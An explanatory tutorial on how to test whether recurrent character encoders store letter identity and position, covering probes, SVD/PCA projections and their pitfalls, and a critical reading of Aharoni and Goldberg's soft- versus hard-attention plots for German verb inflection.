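# Testing what character encoders store: projections and probes of character identity and position in recurrent hidden states

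## Recurrent character encoders and the three things they might store

A recurrent character encoder is a neural network that reads a word one character at a time and turns it into one or more vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers). A second network, the decoder, produces an output sequence from those vectors. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the pair for translating phrases, and researchers soon applied it to strings of characters, for instance to turn spelling into pronunciation. The numbers in the vectors are not labelled, so we need experiments to find out whether they record which letter the encoder has just read, where that letter stood in the word and what stood around it.

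A much-studied task for these networks is morphological inflection, in which the network receives a word's dictionary form and a grammatical description and has to spell the inflected form. For example, given German "hart" ("hard") and a description that includes "adjective, masculine, superlative", it should produce "härtestem". Most letters of "hart" are copied in order, the a becomes ä, and the network has to add an ending that isn't in the dictionary form. The survey *Computational Morphology with Neural Network Approaches* (2021) credits the first encoder-decoder for this task to Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Morphological Inflection Generation Using Character Sequence to Sequence Learning*.

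### How the encoder reads a word

A lookup table supplies a vector for each character, its embedding. Training sets the numbers in this table along with the network's other weights. The encoder also keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates after every character:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th character, and $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the states before and after the update. Encoding "Hart" takes four updates, all with the same function $f$ and the same weights. The function receives the letter through $x_t$, but it doesn't receive the letter's position, because $t$ only labels the steps and is not an input. If $h_3$ stores the fact that r came third, that information must come from the order of the updates.

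In the simplest recurrent network, $f$ adds up weighted copies of the two vectors and squashes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. Repeated squashing weakens the training signal from distant steps, so most encoders use one of two designs with gates: the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, or the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU) of Cho and colleagues. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies, coordinate by coordinate, with another vector. The GRU's update gate $z_t$ works like this:

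$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

The vector $u_t$ is a candidate for the new state, which the network computes from the current character and the old state (a second gate, the reset gate, limits how much of the old state goes into it). The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Each coordinate of the new state is a mix of its old value and the candidate's, in proportions set by the gate. If the old value is 0.8 and the candidate value is −0.2, a gate of 0.1 gives 0.7, which keeps most of the old content, and a gate of 0.9 gives −0.1. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) uses this convention. Cho and colleagues wrote $z$ the other way round, so that a high gate keeps the old state, and anyone comparing gate values across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

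The equation suggests one way to store order without a counter. If a gate stays at 0.5 throughout "hart", the candidate from the last letter enters the final state at half strength, while the direct contribution of the first letter has shrunk to a sixteenth. The size of a letter's contribution then indicates its position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) observed something related in small trained GRUs, whose gates close gradually as the string goes on.

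An LSTM keeps two state vectors, while a GRU keeps one. Forget and input gates control what accumulates in the LSTM's memory cell $c_t$, and an output gate controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state $h_t$. The cell can hold information that the output gate blocks from $h_t$, so a study of LSTM states has to specify which vector it examined. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs because they have only one state to edit.

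### Per-character states and the final state

When an encoder that runs only from left to right reaches the r in "hart", it has read "har" but not the t. A bidirectional encoder adds a second recurrent network that runs from right to left. At r, the forward network has read h, a, r and the backward one t, r, and the encoder concatenates their hidden states into a single vector for that character. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used this design for the words of a sentence. They pointed out that recurrent networks represent recent inputs better than old ones, so the concatenated vector covers the whole input but mainly represents the symbols around its own.

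The joined vector is a per-character state, so "hart" has four of them. The final state is a single vector for the whole string. In a left-to-right encoder, it is the state after the last character. In a bidirectional encoder, it normally joins the forward state at the last character with the backward state at the first, because each direction has processed the whole string by then. The per-character state at the t of "hart" is not the final state, since its backward half has processed only the t.

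People easily confuse per-character states with the final state, but the two call for different questions. For a per-character state, the question is which letter it represents and where that letter stands. For the final state, it is which letter stood at each position. The final state also has to hold far more information. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat strings of up to nine symbols from an inventory of 30. There are only 270 combinations of a symbol and a position, but about 20 trillion different strings of length nine, each of which needs a distinguishable final state. Even so, their smallest network, with 48 numbers in its state, repeated 95% of the test strings without an error.

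### Identity, position and context

Character identity is which symbol the encoder read: a, b, c and so on. Position can mean at least three things, and context is the other symbols around the one in question. For "hart", with # for the edge of the word:

| Character | From the left | From the right | Share of length | Immediate neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | #\_a |
| a | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | h\_r |
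| r | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | a\_t |
| t | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | r\_# |

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, consider rival hypotheses about how a network labels positions, including counting from the left, counting from the right, using both counts together, and identifying a position only by the symbols before and after it.

The kinds of position can be distinguished only when words differ in length. The r of "härtestem" is third from the left, like the r of "hart", but it is seventh from the right, and its position divided by the word's length is 0.33, compared with 0.75 in "hart". In a set of four-letter words, position from the left determines the other two, so no test on those words could show which kind the states hold. The encoder's direction also matters, because a left-to-right encoder has the same state after "har" whether the word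 ends one letter later or six. That state can hold the distance to the end only as a guess from the letters so far. A bidirectional state can hold the distance from each end, and therefore the word's length.

Position-like quantities appear even in networks not trained to count. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and found a memory coordinate that starts high on each new line and decays with every character until the line ends.

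### What the decoder demands of the states

Training rewards an encoder for storing information that the decoder needs and cannot get elsewhere. This information depends on how the decoder accesses the input.

A decoder without attention works from the final state alone, so everything about the input has to pass through one vector. Bahdanau and colleagues identified this as a bottleneck. In their English-to-French experiments, this kind of model scored 17.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.8 for the same kind of model with attention, and it got much worse as sentences grew longer. The bottleneck is less severe for words because they are short. The model of Faruqui and colleagues has no attention and still spelled 96.2% of inflected forms correctly, averaged over seven datasets. However, its decoder also receives the input character with the same index at each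 step, so when it is about to write the third letter of "härtestem", it gets the r of "hart" directly. The final state of that model therefore need not contain every letter, and a failed attempt to read a letter out of it would be little evidence of what such vectors can hold.

Soft attention gives the decoder all the per-character states at once, as a weighted average. For output step $i$, the decoder receives

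$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp a(s_{i-1}, h_j)}{\sum_k \exp a(s_{i-1}, h_k)},$$

where $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's own state and $a$ is a small network that scores how well each $h_j$ fits the current need. The burden of holding the whole string is gone, but a new one takes its place. The index $j$ affects the score only through $h_j$. In "barbarisch" ("barbaric") both a's stand between b and r. If the states held only the letter and its immediate neighbours, both a's would get the same score and the same weight, and the decoder would have no way to pick out the second. Either position or wider context has to be in the states. Aharoni and Goldberg (2016), in *Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention*, suspected that soft attention pushes position into them, and compared the two kinds of attention on inflection to find out.

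In their alternative, hard monotonic attention, the decoder reads one per-character state at a time through a pointer that only moves forward. The decoder either writes a letter or takes the action "step", which advances the pointer. With the obvious alignment, and without the start- and end-of-word markers, the actions for the example are h, step, ä, step, r, step, t, e, s, t, e, m. The pointer's position is the number of steps so far plus one. The decoder receives each of its own previous actions as input, so it can track this position without help from the encoder.

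The decoder still needs context from letters further right. "Hager" ("gaunt") begins with the same two letters as "hart" but keeps its a in the superlative, "hagerstem". When the pointer reaches the a, the decoder has received only the states for h and a, but whether to write ä depends on the letters that follow. The state at the a must therefore contain information about those letters, which the backward half of a bidirectional encoder can provide.

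Hard monotonic models can differ in these demands. Aharoni and Goldberg took their alignments from a separate program before training began. Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, trained the network to learn the alignment along with the spelling, and reached 94.4% accuracy on inflection against 92.9% for soft attention. The simpler of their two monotonic models scores every per-character state against the decoder's state, much as soft attention does, and then rules out all characters before the one it last attended to. Storing position in the states could help this model too, if only to distinguish candidates further ahead.

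### Recurrent layers in current models

Small recurrent networks are convenient to study: the input is a handful of symbols, the state is one short vector, and the experimenter knows exactly what a correct answer is. Karpathy and colleagues called character-level models an "interpretable testbed" for this reason. But recurrence has also returned to large language models, through state-space models and related layers. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of Mamba-2, one such layer, as

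$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t,$$

an old state scaled down plus a new input scaled up. The resemblance to the GRU is plain. The main difference is that $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input and not on the previous state, which makes the update linear in the state and much faster to train.

Recent open models such as Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0 and Kimi Linear combine layers of this family with a smaller number of attention layers. These hybrids read tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of single letters, and findings about an LSTM with a 100-number hidden state may not apply to them. The same questions still apply, and experiments on hybrids provide some of the clearest examples of the distinctions below.

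### Present, used, explained

The weakest claim about position is that the information is present in the state. For example, the state at the r of "hart" might let a researcher recover the fact that r is the third character. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a classifier trained on frozen states to predict a property of the input. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its limits in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe's success does not show whether the decoder uses the same information. States can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing.

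Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how well a probe can recover information that an encoder's task doesn't need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on the last state of a bidirectional LSTM still told past from present 78% of the time, compared with 80% when the encoder was trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this tense information came from pretrained word embeddings, which character encoders usually don't use. With randomly initialized embeddings, probe accuracy for this type of encoder fell to about 63%. That is still above chance, so the warning also applies to character encoders, though less strongly.

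A stronger claim is that the decoder uses the information. Testing this requires an intervention that changes the state to indicate fourth place instead of third, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, did this in Qwen3.5, with prompts that list eight key-value pairs and ask for one value. They copied the output of one block of recurrent layers, at the last position, from a source prompt into a target prompt. In 97–99% of cases the model then answered the source prompt's question. Deleting the same block was far less informative. In one version of the task accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated, so a researcher who had only tried deletion might have concluded that the block didn't matter.

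A model can also use stored information for one purpose but not another. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) instructed hybrid models to answer only in French, then discarded the recurrent state and kept what the attention layers had stored. When asked which language to use, such a model named French, but it still answered ordinary English questions in English.

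The strongest claim is that we know how the network computes the result. For position in "hart", that would mean explaining which gates and weights make the state after the third update differ from the state after the second, and how the decoder uses that difference to choose a letter. Such an account should also predict the states for strings the network has not yet been given. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against treating evidence for one level of claim as evidence for the next. By their account, a successful probe shows that a property is decodable, and a successful intervention shows that changing the state changes the output under the tested conditions. Neither identifies *the* mechanism, because several different computations can pass the same tests.

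## Collecting hidden states and projecting them to two dimensions

The easiest way to look for letters and positions in an encoder's hidden states is to plot them. The researcher runs the trained encoder over a sample of words, saves one vector per character, reduces each vector to two numbers and looks at where the letters and positions fall in the scatter plot. The plot can support only the weakest of the three claims, that the information is present. If the a's and the e's form separate groups, the states distinguish a from e, but if first and last letters are mixed together, the states may still encode position in directions that the plot leaves out.

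### Which states to collect

It is sensible to start with the vectors the decoder receives, which are the per-character states if the model uses attention and the final state otherwise. Each point in a plot of final states represents a whole word, so the points need a different colouring from those in a plot of per-character states. Three copies of the plot can be coloured by the word's first letter, its second letter, and its length, respectively.

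With an LSTM there is also a choice between the hidden state and the memory cell. PyTorch's *LSTM*, the reference page for the LSTM in a widely used software library, gives the relation between them as

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the output gate and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that one coordinate of the cell counts characters by adding almost 1 at each step. It stands near 3 at the third letter and near 9 at the ninth. But tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(9) is 1.000, so in the hidden state the two positions are practically the same number. A plot of the cells could display a counter that a plot of the hidden states misses. Collecting the cells takes more work, though: the library returns the top layer's hidden state for every character but the cell only for the last step, so one has to feed the encoder one character at a time.

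In a bidirectional encoder, projecting the forward and backward halves together shows what the decoder receives, and projecting them separately shows which half a pattern comes from. An ordering by distance from the end, for instance, should come from the backward half. This reasoning fails for some encoders with several layers. In PyTorch's version, both directions of the second layer take the first layer's joined output as input, so the top "forward" half has also received information about letters further right. Aharoni and Goldberg also used two layers, but their equations keep the two directions separate in both, so each half of the output carries information from only one direction.

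Padding can also change the hidden states. Software usually processes words in batches and fills up the shorter ones with a padding symbol. If "hart" shares a batch with "barbarisch", a backward network may read six padding symbols before the t, and the states of "hart" then depend partly on which other words were in the batch. PyTorch's "packed" sequences avoid this.

### Which words to sample

In the German infinitives "lachen", "machen", "suchen" and "kochen" (laugh, make, search, cook), every c is third, every h fourth, every e fifth and every n sixth, and no letter occurs in two different positions. An encoder that stored only the letter would therefore produce states that sort perfectly by position, and a plot with the points coloured by position would look like strong evidence that the encoder also stores position.

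Real samples have the same problem in a less extreme form. German infinitives, for example, nearly all end in -en or at least in -n. The encoder's states depend on the word it reads, not the word the decoder writes, but the input words can be just as regular. In three of the four German verb tasks in Aharoni and Goldberg's smallest dataset, the input is a second-person plural or a plural imperative. These forms almost always end in -t ("legt", "leget"), so a group of last letters in a plot of these words would consist largely of t's.

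This pattern extends beyond German verbs. In *The "handedness" of language*, Ashraf and Sinha (2018) used the Gini index to measure how unevenly letters occur in the first and last positions of words. The index is 0 if all letters are equally common in a position and 1 if the same letter always fills it. In a list of about 58,000 English words, the index was higher for the last position than for the first, and the difference was half the average of the two values. Common suffixes explain part of this difference, but it was still a third of the average in a list of root words without affixes. The same asymmetry appeared in at least 23 other languages.

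The remedy is to compare a natural sample with a balanced one, in which every letter occurs equally often in every position. One way to approximate the balanced sample, based on Ashraf and Sinha's control, is to randomly reorder the letters within each word. This keeps the word lengths and overall letter frequencies but removes the link between letter and position. However, it can turn "hart" into "trha", and an encoder trained on German may respond oddly to strings unlike any in its training data.

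Drawing selectively from natural words avoids this while still giving the encoder only real words. One might take 20 r's from second place, 20 from third and 20 from fourth, do the same for a, e and other letters that occur in all three places, and drop the rest. The neighbouring letters would still vary with position, since an r in second place tends to follow a consonant that can begin a word, as in "Brot" or "Traum". The issue hardly arises for encoders trained on random strings, like those of Csordás and colleagues, because a sample drawn without selection is already balanced.

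If an ordering by position appears in the natural sample but not in the balanced one, the letters produced it. If it appears in both, the states hold something other than the current letter that changes with position, which could be position itself or a regularity in the neighbouring letters.

### From a matrix to a plot

The next step is to stack the states in a matrix $H$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, one row for each state and one column for each coordinate. A sample of 500 characters with 200-number states gives a matrix of 500 by 200. Subtracting each column's mean moves the centre of the point cloud to the origin. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the centred matrix:

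$$X = H - \mathbf{1}\bar h^\top, \qquad X = U S V^\top.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean state and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of states. $S$ is diagonal and contains the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the states spread along each of these directions. Row $i$ of $US$ gives the coordinates of state $i$ along them, and the plot uses the first two coordinates.

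On centred data this is the same thing as principal component analysis, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain in their review of the method. Of all flat pictures of the points, it has the smallest total squared distance between the points and their images. Its quality as an approximation is the explained variance,

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{\sum_k s_k^2},$$

and every plot should come with this number. It varies enormously between datasets. In one of Jolliffe and Cadima's examples, nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, two components keep over 95% of the variance. In another, winter air pressure at 1,008 points on a map, they keep 34%.

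The signs of the components are arbitrary, so the same states can give mirror-image plots on two computers, and left and right mean nothing in themselves. The plot should use the columns of $US$ rather than those of $U$, because the columns of $U$ all have the same spread, which makes a minor component look as important as the first. Plotting software has a similar effect when it stretches each axis to fill the frame, so both axes should have the same scale.

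The number of states also limits the number of components, because $n$ points span at most $n - 1$ directions after centring. Twenty states of 200 numbers each therefore have at most 19 components, and those may depend more on the choice of the 20 characters than on the encoder.

The projection directions depend on the sample, so if we decompose a natural sample and a balanced one separately, the two plots may differ only because their axes differ. It is better to compute $\bar h$ and $V$ from one sample and apply them to both. A new state $h$ then has the coordinates $(h - \bar h)^\top v_1$ and $(h - \bar h)^\top v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the first two columns of $V$.

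### Colouring the same points twice

The decomposition uses no labels. The researcher adds them afterwards by colouring the points, using one copy of the plot for letters and another for positions. In the first copy, each letter has its own colour. The colours should have no natural order, because a has no more in common with b than with z. German has 30 letters, counting ä, ö, ü and ß, which is too many to tell apart by colour, so it often works better to print the letters as markers, or to colour five or six frequent letters and leave the rest grey.

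The second copy needs an ordered colour scale, so that gradual changes in position look gradual. Aharoni and Goldberg used a scale from blue near the beginning of the word to red near the end. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) further separated position and word identity by averaging the states by position and by input word, then plotting each set of averages separately. They used lighter shades for earlier positions and a different colour for each word.

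The caption has to specify how the colour scale measures position, because the fourth letters of "hart" and "barbarisch" get the same colour when position is counted from the left but very different colours when it is a share of the word's length. If the states of words with different lengths form a smooth gradient under one scale and a jumble under another, that hints at how the encoder represents position. A third copy of the plot, coloured by the preceding letter, can give a similar hint about context.

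### Nine states in three dimensions

A correct plot can still mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose each hidden state has three coordinates. The first two represent the letter, with a at (2, 0), b at (−1, 1.73) and c at (−1, −1.73), forming an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. The third represents position, with −0.5 for first place, 0 for second and 0.5 for third. A b in third place therefore has the state (−1, 1.73, 0.5). Each of the nine combinations of letter and position occurs once.

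The mean is zero and the three axes are uncorrelated, so we can use the axes as the principal components. Their sums of squares are 18, 18 and 1.5. The first two components span the plane of the triangle and keep 36/37.5, or 96%, of the variance, which makes this an excellent plot by the usual standard.

The plot shows three dots, one for each letter. Each dot is three overlapping points, which represent the same letter in first, second and third place. All the information about position is in the 4% that the plot dropped, and two thresholds on axis 3, at −0.25 and 0.25, identify the position of all nine states without an error. A reader who saw only the plot might conclude that the encoder ignores position, because each dot has one letter colour but all three position colours.

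An unbalanced sample would lead to the opposite mistake. If it contained only the a in first place, the b in second and the c in third, the position colours would form three clean groups even if axis 3 didn't exist.

If the positions in all nine combinations are moved to −3, 0 and 3, the sum of squares on axis 3 rises to 54, out of a total of 90. Position becomes the first component, with 60% of the variance, and the two letter axes have 20% each. Because the letter axes are tied, every direction in their plane is equally good as a second component, and the software returns an arbitrary one. If it returns axis 1, a lands at 2 while b and c both land at −1, so the encoder appears unable to distinguish b from c. If it returns axis 2, the same states put the letters at 0, 1.73 and −1.73, all well apart. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are not, and comparing $s_2$ with $s_3$ reveals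 them. When the two values are close, a plot that shows component 2 without component 3 shows a nearly arbitrary direction in the plane they span.

The third version returns to the small spacing, adds 10 to every value on axis 3, and skips the centring. The mean state is now (0, 0, 10), and the positions are at 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The sum of squares on axis 3 rises to 901.5, while the sums on the other two axes stay at 18 each. The first direction is now the direction of the mean. It accounts for 96% of the summed squares, which is easy to confuse with the 96% in the first version, but for only 4% of the variance. Position appears in this plot only because the offset lies on the position axis. If we had added the 10 on a fourth axis, where the states don't differ, all nine points would have the same first coordinate, leaving only one dimension of the plot to show how they differ.

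It is easy to forget to centre the data, since scikit-learn's *TruncatedSVD*, a common tool, doesn't do it. The example on its reference page uses a table of random numbers between 0 and 1, with half of the columns set to zero. The first singular value is 35.2 and the second is 4.6, so the first component looks much more important, but it explains only 1.6% of the variance, while the second explains 5.1%.

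A paper's wording may not make clear whether the data were centred either. Jolliffe and Cadima complain that some fields use the name SVD only for the uncentred version. They also point out that many centred and uncentred components resemble each other, especially when the mean is large. In the nine-state example, components 2 and 3 of the uncentred version are exactly the letter plane from the first plot, so those two are worth looking at when someone has skipped the centring.

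### Variance is not importance

A two-dimensional plot shows what varies most in the hidden states, not everything they store. This matters because networks don't give roughly equal variance to all the information they use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small non-recurrent networks to report two facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last layer before the output had to supply both to the same kind of simple readout.

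*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, reports that in that layer the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, and no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still reported the easy fact perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. The network did use the low-variance direction, since shifting the states along it flipped the answers about the hard fact without changing those about the easy one.

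Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap. Facts that were rare in the training data also took up less variance. The bias doesn't always favour the easy fact. In one type of image network, shape took up the most variance even though it was learned most slowly. The shares were also unequal in transformers that classify strings of letters. The experiments didn't include recurrent encoders, but these probably have a similar imbalance. The current letter is given in the input, whereas the encoder has to compute the distance from the end, so letters might well obscure position in a plot even when the decoder relies on both.

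The size of the alphabet also affects the shape the states form. Aitken and colleagues trained encoders on a toy translation task with three input words. After they removed the effect of position, the average states for the words formed a triangle like the one above. With more words, the triangle becomes a simplex whose corners are all equally far apart. Two or three components kept over 90% of the variance in their plots for this task.

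An alphabet of 26 letters arranged as a simplex needs 25 dimensions and spreads its variance equally over all of them. Two principal components keep 2/25, or 8%, of that variance, so an orderly arrangement can still produce a low explained variance.

The first principal component need not reflect the property with the most total variance. Suppose the letters have a variance of 1 in each of their 25 directions, and position has a variance of 2 along a single axis. Position is then the first component and dominates the plot, although the letters account for 25/27 of the variance. A strong gradient by position along the horizontal axis therefore does not show that the encoder stores position more strongly than letters. Comparing the two requires adding up the variance due to each across all directions.

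### Units

Rescaling one coordinate changes the principal components, even though the states still hold the same information. If we multiply axis 3 of the nine states by six, the positions at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 move to −3, 0 and 3, and the plot that showed only letters now shows position along its first component.

When measurements are in different units, the standard remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, as Jolliffe and Cadima describe. For the nine states, this makes the variance equal along all three axes and in every other direction. The choice of plane for the plot is then arbitrary, and any plane keeps 67% of the variance.

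Hidden states usually don't need to be standardized before projection. All coordinates of an LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so they already share a scale, and standardizing would give coordinates that barely change as much influence as those that vary most. Standardizing is more useful for memory cells, where one coordinate may count up to 9 while another stays within a few tenths, and for joined states in which one half varies much more than the other. It is reasonable to plot the states both with and without standardizing and to distrust any pattern that appears in only one plot. Neither plot shows how much each coordinate matters to the decoder, which applies its own weights, so a coordinate with tiny values can still have a large effect if its weight is large.

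### Components 3 to 10

Examining later components takes almost no extra work, because the decomposition has already computed them. One can plot components 3 and 4 against each other, then 5 and 6, with the same two colourings. For position, a small separate plot for each component is often clearer, with the letter's place in the word on the horizontal axis and the component's value on the vertical axis. In the first version of the nine states, component 3 would show three clean steps.

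Ten components may not be enough. When Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks on additional easy facts, the hard one moved to later and later components. The same can happen with letters. If the 26 letters have a variance of 1 in each of their 25 directions and position has a variance of 0.5 on its own axis, position is component 26. The first ten components keep 39% of the variance, all of it from letter identity. Maps such as t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours together, don't reliably solve this problem, because they can produce shapes that aren't in the data. A classifier trained on all the coordinates could still find position in component 26.

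## A published example: soft and hard attention compared in 2017

A soft-attention decoder doesn't have to work through the input from left to right, but Aharoni and Goldberg's did so almost perfectly on German verbs. They used plots of this kind to investigate whether its encoder had learned to store each character's position, which would help the decoder keep track of where it is in the input. Their first draft, *Sequence to Sequence Transduction with Hard Monotonic Attention* (2016), already contained the comparison with hard attention, and they presented the revised paper at a conference in 2017.

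### The two models

Both encoders are two-layer bidirectional LSTMs with 100 numbers per direction, so each character's state has 200 numbers. The soft-attention decoder reads a weighted average of these states, while the hard-attention decoder uses a pointer to read one state at a time.

One of the words the models had to change was "flog" ("flew"), whose subjunctive is "fliege". The hard-attention decoder wrote both i and e while at the o, then advanced to the g. The soft-attention decoder aligned the o with i alone, and the g with both e and g. Both decoders went through the word in order, but a linguist would expect the hard-attention alignment.

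The states in the plots come from a small dataset that Dreyer, Smith and Eisner compiled from the lexical database CELEX for *Latent-Variable Modeling of String Transductions with Finite-State Methods* (2008). It has four tasks, each requiring a network to turn one German verb form into another, and a network trains on only 500 pairs of words. Averaged over the tasks, the hard attention model spelled 89.44% of the test words correctly and the soft attention model 87%. Both did about equally well on the training words, so the soft model was worse at generalising to new ones.

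Hard attention also did better on the largest datasets they used, which come from Wiktionary, averaging 96.55% against 95.7%. Soft attention did better only on the SIGMORPHON 2016 dataset, which has about 12,800 training pairs for each of ten languages. It averaged 96.34% against 95.61% for hard attention, although hard attention was still slightly better on German, Russian and Spanish. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that soft attention is better suited to languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where the vowels of an ending depend on vowels further back in the word. They plotted only states from the small German dataset, so a strong trace of position in the soft-attention encoder might be typical of soft attention in general, or only of soft attention trained on 500 words.

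### Four plots of 500 characters

Aharoni and Goldberg picked 500 characters at random from the input words of the development set. They saved the encoder's state at each character, reduced each state from 200 dimensions to two with an SVD, and plotted the points twice for each model, coloured once by letter and once by position.

In the plots coloured by letter, states for the same letter were close together in both models, but the hard-attention model had "much more isolated character clusters". In the plots coloured by position, both models showed some ordering, but it was much clearer for soft attention, where the colours made a "nearly-perfect red-to-blue transition" along the horizontal axis. The soft-attention states therefore vary most along a direction that roughly follows position in the word, from beginning to end.

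The strength of the claim varies between versions. In the draft, Aharoni and Goldberg wrote that the horizontal axis "correlates very strongly" with position, but gave no coefficient. In the conference paper, they wrote that the soft model "seems" more sensitive to position and that the type of attention "may" explain this. On the conference poster, they dropped the hedges and wrote that soft attention is "more sensitive to location" and hard attention "more sensitive to characters". The hedged wording fits the evidence better, because the comparison is based on looking at four scatter plots.

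They also don't specify whether the colours represent a character's position counted from the left or its position as a share of the word's length, so the plots don't show which of the two the soft-attention encoder stores.

### Why soft attention might need position

Aharoni and Goldberg give two reasons why soft attention might lead the encoder to store position in its states. Positional information could help the decoder score the characters, and it could prevent "collisions" when the decoder averages their states.

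The scoring argument concerns repeated letters, like the two a's in "barbarisch", which the decoder has to tell apart. The neighbouring letters are sometimes enough to distinguish them. In "entgegentretet", a word from the dataset, no two of the five e's stand between the same pair of letters. But a decoder that relied on neighbours would need a different cue for each e. If the states vary steadily from the start of a word to its end, the decoder can use the same rule for every word, which is to attend a little further along than at the previous step. Aitken and colleagues later found, on other tasks, that attention can work by lining up the position components of encoder and decoder states.

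The collision argument is harder to reconcile with the plots. "Liebt" and "reibt" are both inputs in the same task. If the states held only the letter and the decoder gave half its weight to each of the two vowels, both words would produce the same average of an i and an e, and the decoder couldn't tell "ie" from "ei".

Adding position does not necessarily solve this problem. Let the state be the sum of a letter vector $u$ and a position vector $v$. The averages for the two words are then

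$$\tfrac12\big[(u_i + v_2) + (u_e + v_3)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\big[(u_e + v_2) + (u_i + v_3)\big],$$

which are equal. To prevent the collision, the encoder would have to combine letter and position in some way other than simple addition, so that moving from second to third place changes the state for i differently from the state for e. (The surrounding letters would also help, since a real state contains some context.) The gradient in the soft-attention plot runs in the same direction for all letters, which is what simple addition would produce. It therefore supports the scoring argument more than the collision argument, although the other 198 dimensions could contain letter-specific position information as well.

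The hard-attention decoder has neither problem, because it never averages states and can keep track of its own "step" actions. Aharoni and Goldberg conclude that its encoder does not store position "as strongly", so it may still store some positional information.

### Other explanations for the difference

Letter and position are linked in these verbs, as with the final -t in three of the four tasks, so it is risky to infer from either plot alone that an encoder stores position. The link is less of a problem when comparing the two plots, because it is a property of the words and affects both encoders. This holds only if both plots use characters from the same task, since the inputs in the fourth task are past-tense forms such as "liebte" and "rieb", which end differently. Aharoni and Goldberg don't report which task they used.

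A bigger concern is that the isolated clusters and the weaker gradient may be a single finding. Each plot shows only the two components with the most variance, so spreading the letters further apart can leave position out of the plot. Suppose position has a variance of 2 along one axis in both encoders. In the soft-attention encoder, the two strongest letter axes have variances of 1.5 and 1, so position is the first component. In the hard-attention encoder, they have variances of 3 and 2.5, so position is the third component and doesn't appear in the plot, even though both encoders store it equally well. The actual hard-attention plot does show some ordering by position, but the same effect could have weakened it.

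Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that soft attention encourages the encoder to store position, but the difference, if real, could have arisen in the opposite way. The states of an untrained recurrent encoder already change along the word, because each direction starts from zero and takes a few letters to reach its usual magnitude. Training with hard attention might shrink this trace of position or obscure it with letter information, while training with soft attention leaves it intact. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing both trained encoders with an untrained one.

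The models differ in size as well as attention. According to the draft, the soft-attention model has "significantly more parameters". The hard-attention model's ready-made alignments could also explain the isolated clusters without any reference to position. If the decoder nearly always reads the state at an l just before it writes an l, training would tend to make the states at all l's similar.

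Finally, the plots may show networks that aren't typical. The accuracies come from five random splits of the data for each task, with five networks voting on each split, for a total of 100 networks for each type of attention. Aharoni and Goldberg don't report which ones they plotted. They also don't report the explained variance, or whether they centred the states before the SVD. Centring affects what the horizontal axis means.

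### Lessons from other studies of hidden states

Researchers had been sorting and plotting recurrent states for almost thirty years by then, and had already run into some of these problems. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences with a 29-word vocabulary. He averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences and arranged the averages in a tree by similarity. Nouns and verbs formed the two main branches, and the noun branch split into animate and inanimate nouns.

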